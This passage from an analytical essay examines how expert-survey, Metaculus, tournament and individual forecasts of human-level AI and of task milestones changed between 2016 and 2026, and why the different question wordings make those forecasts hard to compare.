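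Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later and the number of years remaining also rose, so the FAOL forecasts do not show researchers expecting automation sooner after GPT-3. Six more years without full automation would account for only about five of those 26 years.

This is still weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. Few people answered the question, and the averaged curve rises by only about 0.3 percentage points a year near its middle, so a small change in the average probability shifts the date by many years. If answers were as spread out as those for HLMI, the difference between the 2016 and 2022 dates would have a standard error of about 16 years and a 95% margin of error of just over 30 years, so a shift of 26 years could be due to chance.

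The FAOL date also depends heavily on extrapolation. In 2016, the median fixed-years answers were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50, which give almost no information about when the chance would reach 50%. A gamma curve with shape 6 and a scale of 21.7 years fits all three answers to within 0.04 percentage points and reaches 50% after about 123 years. A curve with shape 2 and a scale of 187 years fits them to within about half a percentage point, but takes about 314 years to reach 50%. Respondents would hardly notice the difference between these curves over the 50 years they were considering.

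When the 2022 results came out, readers could not compare the two questions. In the first version of its report, on 3 August 2022, AI Impacts said that it had not yet analysed the FAOL answers and that its HLMI date was therefore probably earlier than an overall estimate would be. Grace repeated the warning in the announcement the next day, writing that the figure "biasedly" left those answers out. The aggregate FAOL date for 2022 appeared in the paper on the 2023 survey, dated January 2024, so the early debate about whether timelines had shortened by eight years was entirely about HLMI.

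### The easier definition used in 2019

The fresh sample's "human-level" definition differed from the original one in several ways.

| | High-level (2016, 2022 and the 2019 panel) | Human-level (2019 fresh sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Human standard | Human workers | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Cost | Machines must be cheaper | No condition |
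| Machines | Must work unaided | Must be able to do the tasks collectively |
| Course of science | Assume no major disruption | No assumption |

Zhang and colleagues took the economically relevant tasks from O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up current occupations. Machines could fail at almost a tenth of those tasks and still meet their definition. Of the differences in wording, only the missing assumption about science would tend to make the date later.

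The new sample still gave a date two years later than the 2016 respondents did. If researchers paid little attention to the details of the definitions, opinion was stable between 2016 and 2019, but the date is a poor guide to when machines will meet either definition. If they did take the details into account, they must have become more cautious, and the easier definition hid the change.

The two definitions can be compared within one year only through the panel, which saw the original definition again. Its 2019 date was 2076, 16 years later than the fresh sample's date for the easier event, as one would expect if the definition mattered. But the panel's date had already been four years later than the full sample's in 2016, so the definition might explain only about 12 years of the gap. The panel was so small that even those 12 years could easily be due to who happened to reply. Either way,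 the 2019 date shouldn't count as a third measurement of the forecast in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two framings of one question and that the main result should combine them. In a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski gave the two sets of answers equal weight, replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, and used the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. The table compares the result with the organisers' method.

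| 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date in the table is 2110 rather than the published 2116 because it comes from Adamczewski's own calculation. Combining the two questions gives a 50% date 26 years later than for HLMI alone. Most of the difference comes from including the FAOL answers, since changing the curves and using the median hardly affected the 50% date for either question separately.

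The choice between mean and median matters more at the ends of the curve. In the early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean up. In later years, a few doubters pull it down. The median curve is therefore steeper, starting later and approaching 100% sooner. In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes a typical opinion well. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

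One argument for a combined figure is based on how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the paper on the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing both dates does not stop people from reporting only the earlier one, for HLMI.

Adamczewski notes in a footnote that the answers vary partly because people received different questions, so their range does not simply measure how much experts disagree. A purist might say that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. On this view, a researcher may settle on a date only when answering, so a different form of the question would have produced a different date. Adamczewski still favours combining the answers, and points out that the organisers already average the fixed-years and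 fixed-probabilities forms despite the gap between their results.

Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 survey, but a rough calculation can estimate how a combined date would have changed between 2016 and 2022. The calculation draws a simple curve through the published 10% and 50% dates for each question, then averages the HLMI and FAOL curves with equal weight. Depending on the type of curve, the combined 50% date is between 2085 and 2088 for the 2016 survey and between 2091 and 2097 for the 2022 survey. The date would have moved six to eight years later, while the time remaining would have stayed at about 70 years. This shift is also very uncertain because few people answered the FAOL question, but the 2022 survey would hardly have been reported as showing that timelines had become eight years shorter.

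### Does keeping the wording constant solve the problem?

The best argument for comparing the 2016 and 2022 HLMI dates is that AI Impacts kept almost all the wording the same. Even a question that always produces dates 20 years too early could still show whether opinion has changed. This works only if the effect of the wording also stays the same.

The wording of the question may affect the direction of the trend as well as the forecast date. Between 2016 and 2022, the gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) grew from 77 to 104 years, although neither question changed in any important way. In the 2019 panel, people given the fixed-years form became more cautious, while those given the fixed-probabilities form barely moved. Both comparisons involve few people, so chance could explain the differences.

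Even a constant wording effect can distort the size of a change if it multiplies the expected wait. Suppose one form of the question always produces waits twice as long as the other, as in the 2023 survey. If everyone then shortened their expected wait by a tenth, a 17-year forecast would fall by 1.7 years and a 34-year forecast by 3.4 years.

Changing the order of the questions could also affect the forecasts, even if the wording stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the order and flow of the questions changed that year. Question order may explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

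A large change of opinion should still be visible despite these wording effects, as it was in 2023. The HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier that year, and even the fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years first reported for both groups combined in 2022. Neither date moved earlier by a comparable amount between 2016 and 2022.

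## Did researchers change their forecasts for particular tasks, and were they right?

Researchers changed their forecasts for some tasks by decades, while their forecast for HLMI barely moved. Respondents also forecast when AI would reach a series of milestones, which are specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The 2016 survey had 32 milestones, and at least 24 people answered each one. Some of the forecast dates have now passed, and AI systems have reached other milestones long before their forecast dates. The largest errors so far are in mathematics, where AI reached milestones decades earlier than respondents expected.

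### Milestones in 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues asked their new 2019 sample about 18 of the 2016 milestones, giving each respondent three. For 13 of the 18, the 50% date was earlier than in 2016. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29.3 years earlier. The date moved 24.7 years earlier for writing a *New York Times* bestseller and 11.9 years earlier for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals.

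These changes are notable because the 2019 criterion was harder to satisfy. In 2016, respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, respondents estimated when someone would have done it and made the result public. A task can be feasible for years before anyone does it, so people with unchanged beliefs should have given later dates. The bestseller task also became harder because the machine now had to write a novel that actually reached the list, rather than a novel or short story good enough to do so.

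Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier date in 2019 shows a change of belief, while a later date might reflect only the expected delay between feasibility and achievement. Their argument holds for most milestones, but at least one became easier. The 2016 wording required a robot to assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware, while the 2019 wording allowed specialised hardware.

The count of 13 also depends on how the team combined the answers. With the original method, which averages the respondents' curves, forecasts for only seven of the 18 milestones moved earlier. The table shows median answers for eight of the 18, from respondents who estimated the number of years until a 50% chance of each milestone.

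| Milestone | Shift in 50% date, median parameters | Shift in 50% date, mean of the curves | Median wait given in 2016 (years) | Median wait given in 2019 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 29.3 years earlier | 18.5 years earlier | 35 | 12.5 |
| Bestselling novel | 24.7 years earlier | 14.7 years earlier | 30 | 15 |
| Publishable theorems | 11.9 years earlier | 18.0 years earlier | 50 | 20 |
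| All Atari games | 9.4 years earlier | 2.3 years earlier | 10 | 4 |
| Top 40 song | 7.7 years earlier | 0.1 years later | 10 | 5.5 |
| Any LEGO set | 6.9 years earlier | 2.0 years later | 10 | 9 |
| Simple Python code | 3.1 years earlier | 2.9 years later | 10 | 10 |
| Folding laundry | 2.1 years later | 3.7 years later | 5.5 | 10 |

Forecasts for the three most distant milestones moved much earlier by every measure. For tasks that respondents in 2016 expected within about ten years, the apparent drop often comes from the method. For the LEGO task, the median answer in 2016 was 10 years on the fixed-probabilities form and a 58% chance within 10 years on the fixed-years form. Both imply 2026 or sooner, but the median-parameters method gives 2035. That method can combine one person's shape parameter with another person's scale parameter, and the resulting curve can reach 50% at a date that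 neither group's answers support.

The fixed-years form of the question also changed. It covered 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, and 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019, which could have altered the fitted curves even if nobody had changed their mind. Both surveys included the 10-year question, so its answers can be compared directly. The median chance given to a Putnam-level machine within 10 years rose from 5% to 50%, and the chance given to an AI-written bestseller rose from 1% to 20%.

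The team repeated the shuffling test it had used for HLMI, with two measures of the difference between the curves. One adds up the gap between them over a century, and the other takes the largest gap in any single year. On the first measure, three milestones changed significantly: sorting images of unfamiliar objects, winning at Atari, and the Putnam competition. On the second, only the Putnam change was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.01), and one result that strong among 18 is not surprising. The bestseller milestone narrowly missed significance on both measures (p = 0.055 and 0.074), and the theorems milestone was not close to significant on either (p = 0.27 on each). A joint test of all the milestones was significant on the first measure (p = 0.003) but not on the second (p = 0.41).

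By contrast, among the small panel of people who answered in both years, those who got the fixed-probabilities form gave longer waits for their milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), although three years had passed. Individual answers also changed a lot. One panel member cut their estimate for a Putnam-level machine from 200 years to 5, while another raised theirs for an AI-written bestseller from 50 years to 70.

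### How far the dates had moved by 2022

The ESPAI rounds give a cleaner comparison because the milestone questions hardly changed. In the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues plotted the 2022 milestone dates on a chart without printing the numbers, but we can roughly estimate those dates from other numbers in the paper. It gives the 2023 dates for the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away, and the amount by which answers on the fixed-probabilities form fell between 2022 and 2023, excluding extreme answers.

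| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | Fall in the wait given, 2022 to 2023 (years) | Confidence interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Bestselling novel or story | 2049 | 2033 or earlier | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

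The date for theorems moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, and hardly any of that change seems to have come after 2022, so respondents in 2022 had probably already put it at around 2045. For the bestseller, adding the six-year fall back to the 2023 date of 2033 gives a 2022 date of about 2039 at the latest, at least ten years earlier than in 2016. The same calculation for the Putnam competition gives about 2036 at the latest. These figures are rough because they combine a date from the whole sample with a change measured in half of it.

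Forecasts did not move earlier for every task. The virtual-world task requires a machine to experiment in a simulated environment and write down the equations that govern it, and its forecast date was four years later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey. But forecasts for the most distant milestones, where respondents had the most room to change their minds, moved substantially before ChatGPT appeared, while the HLMI date did not.

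### Why an earlier bestseller need not mean earlier HLMI

As the definition of HLMI implies, the slowest task sets the earliest possible date. If T₁, T₂, … Tₙ are the dates at which machines master each task, then

T(HLMI) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A respondent who thinks machines won't be able to do plumbing or surgery until 2060 can move their forecast for an AI-written bestseller from 2049 to 2034 without changing their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

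When forecasts are probabilities, whether an earlier date for one task should also bring HLMI forward depends on how the tasks are related. Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 50% chance of doing the hardest task by 2060 and raises their chance of writing a bestseller by then from 60% to 90%. If any machine able to do the hardest task could also write the bestseller, the chance of both stays at 50%. If the two tasks are independent, the chance of both rises from 30% to 45%, and the HLMI date should move earlier. Leaving HLMI unchanged is therefore consistent only if the forecaster already expected the bestseller to come before the hardest task in nearly every scenario.

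This explanation works less well for the theorems. In 2016, respondents forecast 2059 for the theorems and 2061 for HLMI, so mathematics looked like one of the last tasks AI would master. When the theorem forecast moved to the mid-2040s, respondents must have expected some other task to delay HLMI, or else they had not derived their HLMI date from particular tasks at all.

The 2019 data favour the second possibility. Zhang and colleagues compared 266 people's HLMI forecasts with the same people's 782 milestone forecasts and found no significant correlation. On a logarithmic scale the coefficient was 0.067 (p = 0.70), so someone who expected to wait twice as long for HLMI would expect to wait only about 5% longer for a milestone, since 2^0.067 is about 1.05. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, the figure is about 30%. If researchers had applied one general view of AI progress to every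 question, the two kinds of forecast should have been much more closely correlated. Careless answers would also weaken the correlation, so the result does not prove that researchers treated the two subjects separately.

A technical advance can also seem relevant to one task but not the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecast date for an AI-written bestseller changed because of recent progress with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Progress with text gave researchers no obvious reason to expect better robots. The 2019 wording also required only that the novel reach the bestseller list, which it might do if enough people bought it out of curiosity about a machine author.

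In 2023, respondents put HLMI at 2047, three years before they expected a machine to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Both forecasts could be right, because human mathematicians hardly ever solve such problems either, so a machine could outperform them all without having solved one. But the order suggests that respondents did not work out their HLMI date by listing difficult tasks and taking the date of the last one.

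### The record up to early 2023

Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by 1 January 2022. In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em poker. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games.

To compare this with the forecasts, the team used respondents' combined curves to find the probability of each milestone being achieved by that date, then simulated 10,000 outcomes. The 2016 curves implied an average of 3.92 milestones achieved, with a 95% range from 1 to 7. The 2019 curves implied 1.65, with a range from 0 to 4, and one was achieved. Neither result differs significantly from the forecasts, but these are weak tests. For the 2016 survey, only zero milestones or more than seven would have been surprising.

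Atari is often the most striking example of a forecast that was too late. The team's method puts the 2016 respondents' 50% date in late 2033, more than 13 years after Agent57. As with LEGO, that date is later than the answers suggest. Half of the 2016 sample gave a median of 10 years, and the other half gave a median chance of 50% within 10 years, so both halves pointed to 2026. Averaging the curves gives 2025, about five years too late. The 2019 responses are more revealing because they came only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57 and still put the date at 2023 or 2024, depending on the method.

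Machines took longer than forecast to master the video game Angry Birds, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2016 respondents expected machines to beat the best human players within three years, sooner than they expected any other milestone. Machines still hadn't done so when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2022. Academic groups with modest computing power had won the game's annual AI competition in most years, so perhaps no large company had tried. The competition's organisers suspected that the task was not yet feasible. Respondents were therefore close on how many milestones machines would reach, but wrong about the order.

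Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks and reached a more favourable result, judging that respondents had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had been met. The count is much higher than two partly because it covers more tasks and another year of progress, which included the release of ChatGPT. It also depends on judgement. For example, Zhang and colleagues had suggested that machines might already be able to write a good school history essay or read aloud like a voice actor, but knew of nobody who had tested recent systems on those exact tasks.

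Levermore summarised the accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every expected time by 1.5. This is evidence against the idea that they were generally too cautious about the near future.

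The researchers' score of about 0.21 is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, expecting ten successes without knowing which, would have scored about the same. Nobody in 2016 knew that ten was the right number, so the researchers deserve some credit for coming close to it. Levermore could count only public achievements, and companies may have had unpublished systems that met more of the milestones.

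### Mathematics by December 2026

The 2016 theorem milestone required machines to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", a task that included "generating the theorems to prove". Respondents put this 43 years away.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Work on this scale counts as routine, and the model did most of it without help. But people chose the problems, so the manuscripts do not show that a machine can also decide which theorems are worth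 proving, as a strict reading of the task requires.

The 2023 survey added a milestone without this condition. A machine would receive "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and have to "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each, were one example. Respondents put the milestone 27 years away, in 2050.

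It took about three. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, an Anthropic model found the central algorithm in a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard logic problems are, on which many results in computer science relied. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model did this with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, itself a Millennium Prize problem.

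The Putnam milestone required a machine to perform "as well as the best human entrants", and the 2016 respondents put it 34 years away. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The Olympiad is a similar contest, but for school students. Even so, after that result and the new proofs, it would be hard to argue that the best undergraduates are still ahead.

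Researchers revised their mathematical forecasts in the right direction, but by far too little. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to prove publishable theorems by 2059. That date moved to the early 2040s in the 2019 survey and was 2045 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, yet their forecast was no more accurate than the 2019 one, which predated GPT-3.

### Laundry and house wiring

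Physical tasks have a different record. In 2016, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, around the start of 2022. Zhang and colleagues list only poker and Atari as milestones achieved by then. Respondents to their own survey had already moved the laundry forecast to about 2026, one of the few forecasts that moved later by both methods of calculation.

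Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This is impressive for a proof of concept, but it does not settle whether a robot could meet the laundry milestone, which also requires matching a shop worker's speed while handling clothes that change shape whenever they are picked up.

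House wiring can be compared directly with mathematics, because both tasks were new in the 2023 survey. A robot would have to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" after a one-sentence description and with no further human input. Respondents put this 17 years away, ten years sooner than the unsolved mathematics problem, but mathematics came first. Late in 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). A system with that record probably could not wire a house unaided.

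### Do errors about tasks carry over to HLMI?

Researchers expected the mathematics milestone to take 43 years, and it took about ten. It is hard to infer from this that HLMI will also arrive in a quarter of the expected time, partly because the forecasts resolved so far are a biased sample. A milestone that researchers expected around 2050 can have been reached by 2026 only if it came early. Those that will arrive on time or late are still unresolved, so a list of resolved long-range forecasts will always seem too cautious.

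But selection can't explain the whole error. In 2016, researchers forecast that only three of the 32 milestones were more than 30 years away, and two of those were mathematical. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave each of those two a 5% chance of being reached within ten years. Researchers clearly underestimated how quickly machines would master mathematics, although the two tasks are so closely related that misjudging both counts as little more than one mistake.

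Forecasters can also err in opposite directions in different fields, so someone whose forecast was 30 years too late for proving theorems and several years too early for folding laundry could still be right about HLMI. AI's results in mathematics would matter more for HLMI if machines that can do research also sped up robotics, but the milestone forecasts contain no evidence about that.

Zhang and colleagues plan to score researchers individually as more milestones are resolved, and to check whether the most accurate ones give different dates for HLMI. This would be a better test than the group's overall record, but it will need many more people or questions. Each respondent in 2019 forecast only three milestones, so a good score could easily be luck.

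## Who did expect AI sooner after GPT-3, and can their forecasts be compared?

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, brought their date for general AI forward by about 20 years between early 2020 and late 2022. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, brought hers forward by ten years. Both were forecasting something easier to achieve than HLMI, which explains much of the gap between their dates and the survey's 2060. The Metaculus date also changed direction more than once, and users brought it forward the most in 2022, two years after GPT-3.

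### The Metaculus dates

Anyone can post forecasts on Metaculus. The platform scores users for accuracy and combines their forecasts into a community date. In January 2020 it began asking when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four conditions, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces in full:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
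- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

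Metaculus also has a harder question, about "general" AI. According to a copy of it on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can exchange text, images and audio with it. It must also have the robotic skills to assemble a model car. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* also lists a high level of expertise in various fields as a condition.

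The dates in the table come from The Decoder, the discussion under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), and Rose Hadshar, who recorded the October 2022 figures when writing up a forecasting tournament.

| Time of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Around early spring 2022 | 2042 | 2057 |
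| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |

The 18-year drop in 2020 looks like a reaction to GPT-3, which appeared at the end of May. But only about 20 people had made forecasts at the start of that year, and most of the drop had disappeared by October 2021. Between early 2020 and then, the forecast date moved by three years, hardly more than in the surveys.

Forecasts on the harder question moved similarly. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), gwern described a plot of the forecasts as an inverted V, with dates drifting later throughout 2021 and then falling steeply. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to show in which month the fall began. Shortly before the fall, or early in it, Metaculus users predicted general AI in 2057, only three years before the survey's date for HLMI.

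New users may explain part of the drop in April 2022. One of Leong's commenters noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the community date were a simple median, the 70 newcomers could have moved it no earlier than the 38th percentile of the original forecasts, even if they had all given earlier dates than everyone else. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so their influence may have been greater.

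The speed of the change surprised Metaculus users. Tamay (2020), in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...*, asked them to predict the date that the platform's best forecasters would give two years later. That date was almost certainly for the easier question, since the harder one did not yet exist when Tamay wrote. When Tamay's question closed in April 2022, users expected the answer to be May 2035, but on 1 July it was June 2030. By December 2026 the community date for the harder question was 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

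### Cotra's revision

In 2020 Cotra published a long report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, and then forecast when someone could afford that much computation. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she said more precisely that such software would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

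In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved it to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She published the update in August 2022, within weeks of the survey's close.

Progress in AI was a fairly minor reason for the change. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance and put a "somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI first. She had previously imagined a system able to do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research might be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly help build better ones. The official definition stayed the same, but she now expected a narrower set of abilities to satisfy it. Steady progress since 2020 came fifth, and surprisingly fast progress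 on some tests came sixth. Last, she corrected her figure for the cost of computing in 2020, which had been too high by a factor of nearly ten.

Most of these changes concerned Cotra's own model, so a machine learning researcher who saw the same systems appear would have had no reason to make them. But the argument about automated research also applies to HLMI, because anyone who accepts that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect it to master the remaining tasks sooner.

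Cotra acknowledged social pressure to forecast earlier dates. Most of her social circle expected AI soon, and she had "constantly heard criticism" that her dates were too late but very little that they were too early. She also suspected a bias in the other direction, because a large revision would make her earlier estimate look less reasonable.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Eli Lifland, another forecaster concerned with AI risk, described a smaller change. Lifland's median moved earlier, to 2050, partly because of results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and partly because of work by Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner. The revised date was still only ten years before the survey's.

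### A tournament with outside forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from people outside both groups, which can be used as a check. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting nearer events, and 89 experts on global risks. Many of the experts worked on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

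One question was when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Unlike the harder Metaculus question, it did not require robotics. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants about two more demanding events.

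| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for passing the tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People who gave a date | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Chance by 2070 of AI that fully substitutes for human labour | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Chance by 2070 of world output growing more than 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| People who answered the later survey | 78 | 58–59 | 23 |

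The superforecasters were more sceptical than the machine learning researchers, because their 2060 matches the researchers' date for HLMI but refers to a much easier event. Their date was also 20 years later than the one Metaculus users gave on the same day for a harder question, which included a robotics requirement. The difference in criteria can't explain this gap, because dropping that requirement should have made the tournament's date earlier. People who choose to answer a question about general AI on a public website evidently differ from good forecasters recruited for a tournament on many subjects. The nine AI experts were closer to Metaculus, but they are too few to represent their field.

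The forecasts in the same table depend heavily on the event. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, even though the labour question also counted a "comparably profound transformation" of the world. The two answers come from overlapping groups of different sizes, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy. Participants answered that survey around or after ChatGPT's release, so the release can't explain the lower numbers.

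Participants gave the dates of 2060 and 2046 themselves. A later date, about 2090, comes from *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, in which Hadshar entered the superforecasters' predictions about the price of computing, spending on it and the efficiency of algorithms into Cotra's model. No superforecaster gave this date for transformative AI, and it relies on Cotra's estimate of how much computation such a system would need, which many superforecasters would probably have rejected. Too few AI specialists had answered the relevant questions to do the same calculation for them.

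The superforecasters differed most from Cotra on how fast spending would grow. They expected spending on the most expensive training run to double every 8.4 years, while she expected it to double every two and a half. Their median forecast for the costliest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a published estimate of the costliest run so far was already higher. Some participants, though skilled forecasters, had also used outdated price data, and so predicted that the cheapest computing would cost more in future than it already did. Cotra's original estimate now looks too late as well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes even 2043 as somewhat late.

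### How much of the contrast is real disagreement?

The groups gave their 2022 forecasts within a few months of each other, but for five different events.

| Event | What AI must do | Physical work | Must be cheaper than people? | 50% date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier | Pass four tests | None | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder | Pass a longer list of tests | Assemble a model car | No | 2040 |
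| Tournament | Pass four tests | None | No | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) |
| Cotra's transformative AI | Change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | None specified | No | 2040 |
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | All of it | Yes | 2060 |

A system could pass every test on the easier Metaculus list and still be unable to run a shop or repair a roof. Ryan Carey, one of Leong's commenters, warned in April 2022 that AI had almost solved the four tasks, but that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Cotra had made a similar point about her own forecast. In a passage Hadshar quotes, she called HLMI "a stronger condition than transformative AI", which machines could bring about just by complementing human workers.

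In 2022, the date for the easier Metaculus question was 32 years earlier than the survey's HLMI date of 2060. Twelve of those years are the gap between the dates for the two Metaculus questions, so they reflect what the platform asked. How the question was framed could account for another seven to eleven years. Metaculus users choose the years that match given probabilities, much like survey respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing. In 2023, that framing alone gave an HLMI date seven years earlier than the combined answers did. The same difference in 2022 would have moved the survey's date from 2060 to 2053, and a proportional one would have moved it to 2049.

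This leaves a gap of nine to thirteen years between the survey and the harder Metaculus question. Part of that gap comes from the stricter definition of HLMI and part from real disagreement, which may account for about a decade or close to nothing. The estimate is rough, partly because respondents in earlier surveys seemed to pay little attention to definitions. If they had a vaguer idea of human-level AI in mind, more of the gap would reflect real disagreement.

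Changes over time give better evidence of disagreement, since each question kept its wording. The easier question is still a poor comparison because three of its four tests involve language or exam problems, where progress was fastest, while HLMI also requires physical tasks. The harder question includes a robot, yet its forecast date moved 17 years earlier during 2022. Most of the language models and image generators that commenters credited for this change were public before the survey opened on 12 June. The machine learning researchers answered while Metaculus users were revising their forecasts, but the researchers' HLMI date stayed almost the same as in 2016.

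The groups also had different chances to change their minds. Metaculus users can revise a forecast at any time and can see what others think. The tournament's participants had months of discussion, and Cotra spent more than a year on her report. A survey respondent gave a few numbers once, probably alone. Metaculus users also pick the questions that interest them, whereas the survey's respondents agreed to take part before they knew its subject.

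The earlier dates are not independent of one another either. One tournament team suggested that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people such as Cotra and to the Metaculus community, and also cited the 2022 survey as evidence that timelines had shortened by eight years. The easier Metaculus question begins with what expert surveys had found. Agreement among Metaculus, Cotra and the tournament's experts should therefore count for less than agreement among three independent judgements.

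## Did machine learning researchers see GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence?

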